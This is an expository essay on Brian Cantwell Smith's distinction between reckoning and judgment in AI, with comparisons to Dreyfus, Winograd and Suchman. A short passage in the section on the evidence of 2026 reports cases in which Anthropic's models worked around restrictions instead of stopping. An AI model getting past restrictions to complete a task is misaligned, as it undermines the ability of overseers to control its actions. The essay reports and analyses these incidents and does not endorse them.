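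Smith was less categorical than Haugeland, who was "quite confident" that computing machines could never take responsibility. Joshua Schrier (2021) points out in a *Philosophy Now* review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* that Smith was sympathetic to materialist theories of mind and said several times that his arguments do not exclude a genuinely intelligent machine. Smith objected to how people were building AI, and he did not expect any approach then foreseeable to produce judgment.

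### Two fears and a bail hearing

Smith wrote that he was terrified that people might rely on reckoning systems in situations that call for judgment, and that they might be so impressed by reckoning that they come to expect human thought to resemble it.

Suppose a judge has to decide whether to release a man before his trial. A program calculates from his record how likely he is to miss his court date, and the figure is high because he missed two hearings, both while he was in hospital. Somebody chose the category "missed hearing", and it groups people who were in hospital with people who fled. The figure may be quite accurate for people with two missed hearings in general. A good judge asks whether the record describes this man as he is, and cares about the answer, because a mistake could put the man out of work or a witness in danger.

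The first fear comes true if a busy judge simply adopts the figure, and the second if lawyers and the public gradually come to think that justice is consistent scoring. Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman predict a shift of this kind in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, where they expect AI in the courts to encourage a turn from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, towards "codified justice". According to Hauser, Smith also doubted that requiring explanations from AI systems would help, because an explanation has to reduce the system's detail back to coarse categories like "missed hearing". He preferred to keep people involved in how the systems are used.

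The example is an easy case for Smith because the program receives only a few entries from a record. A language model given the whole file would probably use the hospital's letter to flag the figure as misleading. Smith's defenders would then have to argue that the difference between reckoning and judgment lies in who is accountable for the decision. Schrier argues along these lines that, ethically and legally, a decision-maker needs a stake in the outcome to be accountable for it.

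Human judges often fall short of the standard too. Hauser asks what Smith would say about people who lack judgment, since racism and sexism existed in people long before they existed in algorithms. If a prejudiced judge wrongly jails more people than the program would, a defendant has good reason to prefer the program. Smith described judgment as a standard that human thinking should aspire to, so he could accept that people often miss it. But then the fact that people are capable of judgment does not settle whether a person or a program should decide a given case. A court would also need to know how often each makes mistakes, how serious the mistakes are, and who can correct them.

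### Who uses the argument and who uses the words

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a friend of Smith's for over thirty years, used the whole argument in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a talk at a 2026 symposium in his honour. She applied the first step to large language models, which did not exist in their present form when he wrote the book. She said that they receive the world "on a silver platter", as text written by people who have already registered it. She also applied the fourth step, arguing that chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have none, because they have no self for which anything is at stake.

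One of Mitchell's readers, who practises law in New York and teaches a course on AI and litigation, replied that Smith's first fear was already coming true, because law firms were using reckoning tools on problems that demand judgment and lawyers were filing invented case references without checking them. The reply is good evidence that the distinction is useful to a practitioner. It is weaker evidence for Smith's theory, because checking whether a case exists is a mechanical task, and it was the lawyers who failed to exercise judgment.

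The linguists Anastasia Giannakidou and Alda Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, build a new argument on Smith's. They start from the way speakers signal how far they commit themselves to a claim. Someone looking out at the rain says "It is raining", while someone who sees only wet umbrellas says "It must be raining", which is weaker. The strength of the commitment depends on two things, and they write it as

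$$\mu(p \mid C\cap B),$$

where $p$ is the claim, $C$ is the content the speaker has to go on, and $B$ is the speaker's own beliefs and preferences, which affect how far the speaker trusts that content. ChatGPT has $C$, in the form of text, but they argue that it lacks $B$. Following Smith, they add that it also lacks any relation to the world that would give it a notion of truth. It therefore cannot lie, since a liar has to know the truth and decide to hide it.

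Giannakidou and Mari go further than Smith when they say that AI can never be more than a calculating machine "by definition", because it is inanimate and lacks language in Aristotle's sense. Smith's claim is easier to defend because it is about particular kinds of system, so evidence about those systems can bear on it. No experiment could count against Giannakidou and Mari's claim, because they make it a matter of definition.

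*The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* (2026) uses Smith's terms but changes their meaning. It describes a design in which a neural network must reconcile its proposed actions with a formal model of the system's own structure and limits, and says this design achieves "systemic judgement" where older software only reckons. It criticizes older systems for not being "beholden" to their representations. Smith held nearly the reverse view, that a system that judges is beholden to the objects and gives up its representation when it doesn't match them. A program that checks its actions against an internal model has the kind of consistency that Smith refused to call correctness in 1985.

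In *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Peter Lewis and Stefan Sarkadi say that neural networks learn to repeat what people have done, not what people ought to do. This is close to Smith's later view, but they cite only his work on 3-Lisp, so the paper may not be another case of uptake. In their example, an adult playing chess with a child needs patience and empathy as well as good moves. They propose adding a layer in which an agent models itself and others, works out what would follow from an action, and blocks the action if it breaks a norm. They find 3-Lisp's kind of reflection too limited for this because it cannot learn new models of itself. A reader who accepts Smith's third step would doubt that their layer is enough either, because a program can check an action against a norm without caring about the people the norm protects.

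Writers in law and medicine have reached similar conclusions. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, disputes that AI can effectively replace a judge. Ralph Artigliere, a retired judge, and William Hamilton warn in *From Competence to Judgment* (2026) that lawyers will mistake the output of AI tools for judgment. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that doctors cannot transfer their accountability to a system incapable of moral choice. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, one participant says that clinical judgment "is not just data processing" and includes what patients leave unsaid. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts human judgments, which express what a person cares about, with a language model's prediction of the next word.

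This agreement suggests that Smith described something professionals already recognised, but it is not evidence that he influenced these writers. Lawyers and doctors called their work judgment long before 2019, and *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* takes its account of moral agency from Pellegrino, a writer on medical ethics.

### Hinton, Güzeldere and the question of testing

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, was a good friend of Smith's but disagreed with him completely about intelligence. In the University of Toronto's memorial article, Hinton says that chatbots "really do understand what they're saying", in the same way people do. Smith defined reckoning as the work of systems that cannot understand what their representations are about, so if Hinton is right, chatbots do more than reckon, whether or not anything matters to them.

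Güven Güzeldere, a researcher on AI and consciousness who knew Smith at Stanford, disagrees with Hinton. The University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026) reports his view that language models are fulfilling Smith's critique, not "outrunning" it. Mitchell's remark about the silver platter is probably the best support for this. But children also learn many of their categories from what other people say, and where a system got its categories does not settle whether it can now question them. Fluent conversation does not settle the disagreement either, because Hinton can treat it as a sign of understanding and Smith's followers can treat it as very good reckoning.

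We can't look inside other people, but we form reasonable opinions about what they care about by watching what they do when caring means giving something up. A sceptic who concludes that nobody can test for caring may therefore be going too far. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) proposes to assess people and machines by the same observable signs. To find out whether a system works by trial and revision, for example, an assessor would look for a record of its failed attempts as well as the polished result. The paper also counts deciding which problems are worth pursuing as a judgment of value. Signs like these could show that a system is good at making such decisions, but not that the outcome matters to it.

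Smith argued that driving safely in a city requires judgment. Paul Taylor, in a 2021 review in the London Review of Books, *Insanely complicated, hopelessly inadequate*, replied that careful engineering might make a car safe enough even if it "doesn't really know what it is doing". Driverless taxis now carry passengers in San Francisco and several other American cities, which favours Taylor's view. Their use suggests that city driving needs less judgment than Smith supposed, though it doesn't show that a car can judge. Smith never gave a method for telling in advance which tasks need judgment, so people often learn that a task doesn't need it only when a machine does the task well.

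### The evidence of 2026

Mitchell counts AI's gold medals in mathematics competitions as reckoning. By late 2026 AI systems had also proved famous open problems. These proofs fit Smith's account equally well, because a computer can check the steps and a proof is valid whether or not its author cares about mathematics.

Such proofs fit Smith's distinction almost too easily. Finding one involves choosing promising lines of attack, which *Process-Constituted Intelligence* would call a judgment of value. If even this is reckoning, no achievement with a checkable answer could count against Smith. That is consistent with his theory, but it means that evidence for or against it has to come from how systems behave in situations where nobody has specified the right answer.

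Haugeland suggested looking for the ability to distinguish what one is told to do from what one ought to do, which he thought was the deepest human capacity. In October 2026 Anthropic reported cases in which its models had worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

Haugeland had in mind people who refuse an order out of love, faith or conscience, which is nothing like getting past an obstacle to finish a task. The incidents look like what Smith feared, a capable system with too little regard for what its actions do in the world. But they cannot show that the models are incapable of judgment, since people with judgment also cut corners. They also don't show what went wrong. A model that mistook a real restriction for part of an exercise failed to tell appearance from reality, which is Smith's second step, while one that recognised the restriction as real and carried on anyway failed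 at the third.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) suggests otherwise. Training Claude models on ethical dilemmas also improved their conduct in different situations, which would be surprising if they had only learned to match their examples. Good judgment in people carries over between kinds of situations in much the same way.

Smith wrote in 2019 that no approach to AI had "even begun to wrestle" with how to develop judgment, and Mitchell said in 2026 that this was still true. Training that improves conduct in new situations is at least a beginning. But it does not show that anything matters to the model, because the researchers measured conduct, and training can produce good conduct whether or not the model cares. One could say something similar about raising a child, except that a child already has something at stake before anyone teaches it.

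If future models reliably acted well in situations nobody had foreseen, even when this meant failing at their assigned task, Smith's defenders could accept this as judgment and reconsider whether the models had something at stake. They could instead insist that the models still only reckon, but then the distinction would no longer help a hospital or a court predict how a system will behave, and would matter only for deciding who should be held responsible for the result.

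## Where does Smith stand beside Dreyfus, Winograd and Suchman, and who carried his ideas on?

Smith and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an older critic of AI, were both friends of Haugeland. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus thanked Haugeland and other early readers, saying that without them the book would have been easier to read "but also easier to dismiss". Terry Winograd and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, both of whom Smith knew at PARC, each published a critique in the 1980s. All of them thought AI researchers had left out the world in which people think and act, but they drew different conclusions about computers.

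### Dreyfus and the regress of contexts

AI researchers of the 1960s hoped to give a computer human knowledge as a large store of facts, with rules for using them. Dreyfus replied that a fact means little until we know whether it matters, which depends on the situation. A knife on a dinner table calls for a different response from a knife in a fight. A programmer could write a rule for recognising dinners, but the rule would have to pick out the features of the room that count and ignore others, such as the number of insects. Which features count depends on a wider context, which the computer needs another rule to recognise. To stop at the widest context, ordinary human life, the programmer would have to spell out everything that people take for granted.

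Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because they are always in a situation already. They carry expectations over from the moment before, and their bodies and needs make some things stand out. He didn't think a programmer could supply those needs as a list of goals, because people often discover what they needed only when they get it. For example, a man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he did not need before, and the rest of his life then looks different to him.

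Dreyfus expected progress in chess and theorem proving to stall, and he thought no program could translate language as people do, by understanding it in context. Computers have since beaten the best chess players, proved famous theorems and become good translators. But he aimed his argument at programs that were given adult knowledge ready-made. He doubted that a computer could start like a child and learn, but said this question went beyond the psychology and computing of his time. Today's systems do learn, so their success refutes his forecasts more clearly than his argument about rules.

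Dreyfus anticipated much of Smith's 2019 book. He wrote that AI begins where "the facts have already been produced", which is close to Smith's complaint about programs that receive their objects from a programmer. He also worried less about superintelligent computers than about "subintelligent human beings" who model themselves on machines, which is Smith's second fear. Dreyfus quoted Thomas Hobbes's claim that reason is "nothing but reckoning", but the line is well known, so Smith may have found the word "reckoning" elsewhere.

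### Winograd and Flores on commitment and breakdown

Winograd became known for SHRDLU, an early program that responded to typed English. He later wrote a critique of AI, *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, with Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister. Winograd and Flores (1986) treated understanding as a commitment to carry on a dialogue in which "new distinctions" can emerge (quoted in Rutgers University's *Creativity and Commitment*), whereas the usual view was that you understand a sentence if you have the right representation of what it describes. A computer that stores a sentence as a fact hasn't made this commitment, but a colleague who tells you that a report is ready has. If you find that the report has no figures, she owes you an explanation, and the two of you may settle on a more exact meaning of "ready".

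Winograd and Flores took their other main idea, breakdown, from Heidegger. A carpenter pays no attention to a hammer until its head comes loose, and then sees it as an object with properties to examine. They concluded that designers should study where people's work breaks down and what people need to say to one another when it does. Winograd (1987) reported in *Language/Action Perspective* that this approach, which treats language as the main way people cooperate, had led to commercially successful systems.

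### Suchman and the photocopier

Xerox advertised one of its large photocopiers as a machine that anyone could use by pressing a green button, but customers complained that it was too complicated. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the 2007 edition of her best-known book, Suchman recalls that she had a copier installed at PARC and filmed scientists and engineers struggling with it. Meanwhile, her colleagues designed an "expert help system" for the machine, based on the planning theories then common in AI.

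In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the thesis that became the book, Suchman (1985) studied first-time users of this system. It asked what the user wanted to copy, chose a plan for the job and displayed instructions step by step, moving on whenever its sensors detected the expected effect. Suchman encouraged people to work in pairs, because two people sharing a copier tell each other what they think is happening. Her transcripts had four columns: the users' words and actions that the machine could not detect, those it could detect, what it showed the users, and the designers' reason for that response.

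In one session, two users wanted four copies of a three-page document. The display instructions were to load all the pages, but the users loaded only the first, as older copiers required. The sensors registered a document, so the system prompted them to press Start and made four copies of page one. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked. She looked at the display, which showed that the copies had been made. She then loaded page two, and the system prompted her to remove it, because its next step was for her to clear away a finished job.

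Other users made the opposite mistake. To copy a bound document, they first had to make a loose master copy. They took this step for a failure, although the designers intended it. The system could not correct them because it had detected no error.

Suchman traced these troubles to the designers' belief that a plan in a person's head causes their actions. She thought that people use plans as resources and work out what to do from the circumstances as they go. In the 1987 book she compared a plan to a map, which does not control the traveller's movements (quoted in Svein, 2023, *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*). A navigator from Truk in Micronesia can always point towards his destination but cannot describe his course in advance, because he steers by wind, waves and stars. Suchman argued that all action is like this, even that of a European navigator with a charted course.

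Her study covers one machine with very few sensors. A current system with a camera and a microphone could record the user's question and probably detect the two missing pages. That would give the machine access to much of the first column, but it would not show that the users had been following a plan.

### The four critiques compared

| | Dreyfus | Winograd and Flores | Suchman | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
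| What does meaning depend on? | Being in a situation already, with a body and needs | Commitments that people make to each other in conversation | The circumstances, which people interpret together | A system's relation to a world that it can get wrong |
| What is wrong with AI? | It starts from facts without a context | It treats knowledge as facts and communication as the transfer of information | It confuses plans with actions | It reckons with objects that others have registered, and nothing matters to it |
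| Could machines do better? | Not digital computers programmed with adult knowledge | Winograd said in 2026 that language models have no real understanding | She asked what machines can detect, and left the question of minds open | Yes in principle, but by no approach foreseeable in 2019 |
| What should designers do? | Combine the computer's calculation with a person's sense of what is relevant | Build tools for coordinating work and coping with breakdowns | Find substitutes for what people use to repair misunderstandings | Leave judgment to people, and stop calling consistency correctness |

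### Who criticised the theory of computing?

When Smith first came to MIT, he studied the politics of high technology. He soon decided that the social scientists were criticising something other than the computing programmers knew. In a foreword to Smith's last book, Henry Thompson, his friend since their years at PARC, quotes him as saying that he had to go back into "the heart of the beast". Smith came to believe that computer scientists themselves misunderstood computers. His admirers often say this sets him apart from the other critics, and they are largely right.

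Of the three, Dreyfus contrasts most clearly with Smith. He credited the mathematician Alan Turing with "defining the essence of a digital computer" and accepted that such a machine passes through a series of separate, definite states. His argument depended on this. He wrote that human needs are indeterminate, so a machine that exists only as a series of determinate states cannot simulate them. Smith asked in his paper "Indiscrete Affairs" whether computers are truly digital. Turing himself had raised this doubt in a passage that Dreyfus quotes. Strictly speaking, Turing wrote, everything moves continuously, and it is a "convenient fiction" that a switch must be either on or off.

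If Smith was right, the limits Dreyfus found are those of a theory of computers and may not apply to actual computers. This could explain how Smith agreed with so much of Dreyfus's account of thinking and still left room for an intelligent machine. But their positions are closer than they look, because Dreyfus accepted that people could in principle build an artificial agent with a body if its components were enough like ours. He denied only that a digital computer could be such an agent.

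Winograd and Flores fit the contrast less well, because they too attacked the theory of computing. In a passage reproduced in Daily Improvisation's *Winograd and Flores wrote this in 1984. Have things changed much?* (2017), they said that "the current theoretical discourse about computers" was mistaken and that computers have no objective features outside language. But the mistake they had in mind concerned human thought and language, and they wanted designers to correct their picture of people. Smith thought the theory failed even as an account of payroll programs and braking controllers, whether or not anyone compared computers with minds.

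Suchman criticized the theory of action in cognitive science, but she described the copier much as its engineers would have, in terms of states, sensors and preconditions. In 2007 she wrote that she did not want to argue about machine agency "from first principles". She preferred to study how people draw the line between humans and machines in particular cases. Most of Smith's work, by contrast, consists of arguments from first principles.

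### Influence at PARC

According to Thompson's foreword, Winograd met Smith at MIT and invited him to PARC for the summer of 1976. Smith helped to shape Winograd's language KRL, and in his 1985 paper Smith borrowed Winograd's idea of "systematic domains".

Winograd and Smith still agreed about AI fifty years later. In his endorsement of Smith's last book, on Penguin Random House's page, Winograd describes generative AI as poorly suited to roles that require "genuine understanding, care, and responsibility". He made nearly the same point in February 2026 in the abstract of a Stanford talk, which Jellinek (2026) forwarded in *HCI Seminar 2/20, Terry Winograd, Stanford, What's up with AI?*. There he wrote that language models can be useful as long as people always provide "the foundation of care". The abstract does not mention Smith, and Winograd need not have taken the idea of care from him,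 since it is central to Heidegger, whom Winograd was already discussing in 1986.

Smith's influence on Suchman is harder to establish. In her thesis, she thanked Smith, Winograd and other colleagues for conversations that helped her understand cognitive science. Her bibliography lists several works by Dreyfus, who sat on her thesis committee, but nothing by Smith.

Yet the argument of Suchman's thesis, dated February 1985, closely resembles that of the paper on correctness Smith presented that summer. She concluded that designers substitute a description of the situation for access to the situation itself, which is close to Smith's gap between model and world. The copier's designers had not allowed for users who loaded one page at a time, just as the designers at Thule had not allowed for the moon. Two colleagues who discussed such matters could easily have influenced each other, but neither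 text shows which ideas passed from one to the other.

Suchman now studies military AI, a subject close to that of Smith's 1985 paper. In the abstract of her Schwartz Reisman Institute lecture, *Closed worlds and the constitutive outsides of artificial intelligence*, she criticises a US project for joint military command and control and refers to "the realities that escape datafication". She takes the idea of a "closed world" from the historian Paul Edwards, and the abstract does not mention Smith.

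### Collaborators, students and the Toronto chair

Smith's collaborators took different things from him. Des Rivières used the mechanism of reflection in CLOS. Thompson, now a professor at Edinburgh, was drawn to the philosophy. He writes in the foreword that Smith seems to him to have diagnosed a problem that the whole field of computing missed, and that he is asking himself what he can do about it as a practitioner. He gives no example of what he would do differently.

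In February 2026 the University of Toronto held a Festschrift, a day of talks in Smith's honour. People seldom criticise a friend's ideas at such an event, so the general praise is weak evidence of influence. The specific recollections are more useful. Joel Walmsley, a former doctoral student who teaches at University College Cork, remembered unloading a van of books while Smith told him that philosophy had only three questions: "What is there? How do you know? And why should you care?" Smith asks the last question of AI in his account of judgment. The anecdote, from the University of Toronto's report, shows how Smith taught, but not what Walmsley did with the lesson in his own research.

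Güven Güzeldere, a student at Stanford when Smith taught there, showed a recent *New York Times* headline about judgment being the one thing AI lacks. He used it to argue that Smith had foreseen the present debate, but did not suggest that the journalist had read Smith.

The influence of religion on Smith's work came up throughout the day. Thompson called him "a profoundly religious person" who had nothing to do with organised churches. Smith's father was a well-known scholar of Islam and comparative religion, and Smith dedicated a paper called "God, Approximately" to him. This background may be a source of the ethical part of Smith's idea of judgment, which Krishnan could not trace to Heidegger.

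Smith's most prominent student was Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn. After investing early in OpenAI, Hoffman began to wonder what AI meant for humanity and got back in touch with Smith. According to the University of Toronto's memorial article, he told Smith that the entire world needed to grapple with what Smith had been thinking about all his life. Their conversations led to the Reid Hoffman Chair in Artificial Intelligence and the Human, which Smith held from 2018 until he retired.

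Hoffman, an investor in OpenAI, funded the post that Smith held when he published his case that AI systems lack judgment. This influence is well documented but limited. Hoffman thought Smith's questions were important enough to fund, but he did not say that he agreed with his conclusions.

### Science studies and media theory

According to the University of Toronto, Smith's undergraduate course "Minds and Machines" inspired people who went on to careers in science studies and other fields, though the university names only one student from that period, Hoffman. Suchman is Smith's clearest personal link with science and technology studies, the field that examines how people make and use scientific knowledge and machines. Even her book found more readers in computing than in that field, which she attributes to her job at PARC and the publisher's decision to market the book as computer science.

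In media theory, *Reckoning with Everything* (Merkle and Siegert, 2025) is a collection of essays about the spread of computing into the environment. It begins from Turing, the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan and the media theorist Jussi Parikka. Smith also uses the word "reckoning", but its appearance in the title isn't evidence that the collection draws on him.

Merkle and Siegert describe a walker on a Danish beach who identifies a passing ship on a tracking website, traces a stranded buoy to a fishing boat in Normandy, and finds a fish box with a bar code that a logistics company uses to track it from port to port. They conclude that networks now treat things as data before anyone looks at them, and that "the map is the territory". Smith also thought that computers are part of the world they describe and that objects do not come ready-made. But he would have resisted the slogan, because a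 record that still places the box in a harbour when it is on the beach can only be wrong if the record and the box are different things.

### Why Smith has fewer readers

The other three critics gave readers something specific to argue about. Dreyfus named researchers and disputed their forecasts. Winograd had built a celebrated AI program before he criticised the field, and Suchman had transcripts of capable people failing to use a photocopier. Smith told programmers that the theory behind their work was mistaken, but their programs ran anyway. In the foreword, Thompson anticipates a programmer who cannot see "why you should care if the theorists have got it wrong", and mainly advises patience.

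Smith's prose made this harder. Thompson warns that the last book is dense and sometimes highly technical, and suggests that readers put off settling what its terms mean. Smith wanted people to read it more like a novel than a manual, letting the meanings take shape gradually, because he thought the standard vocabulary of computing already contained the assumptions he was questioning. But a claim is hard to test or use while its main terms are unsettled.

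Smith also took a very long time to produce *Computational Reflections*, which appeared 44 years after he finished his doctoral thesis, when Dreyfus's critique had been in print for more than half a century. The problem behind the book began as an assumption that filled one section of one chapter in his plan for the thesis. He reached general readers sooner with *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, which dealt with a subject already in the news. Both the *Times Literary Supplement* and the *London Review of Books* reviewed it, which suggests that his subject was not the only thing that had kept readers away.
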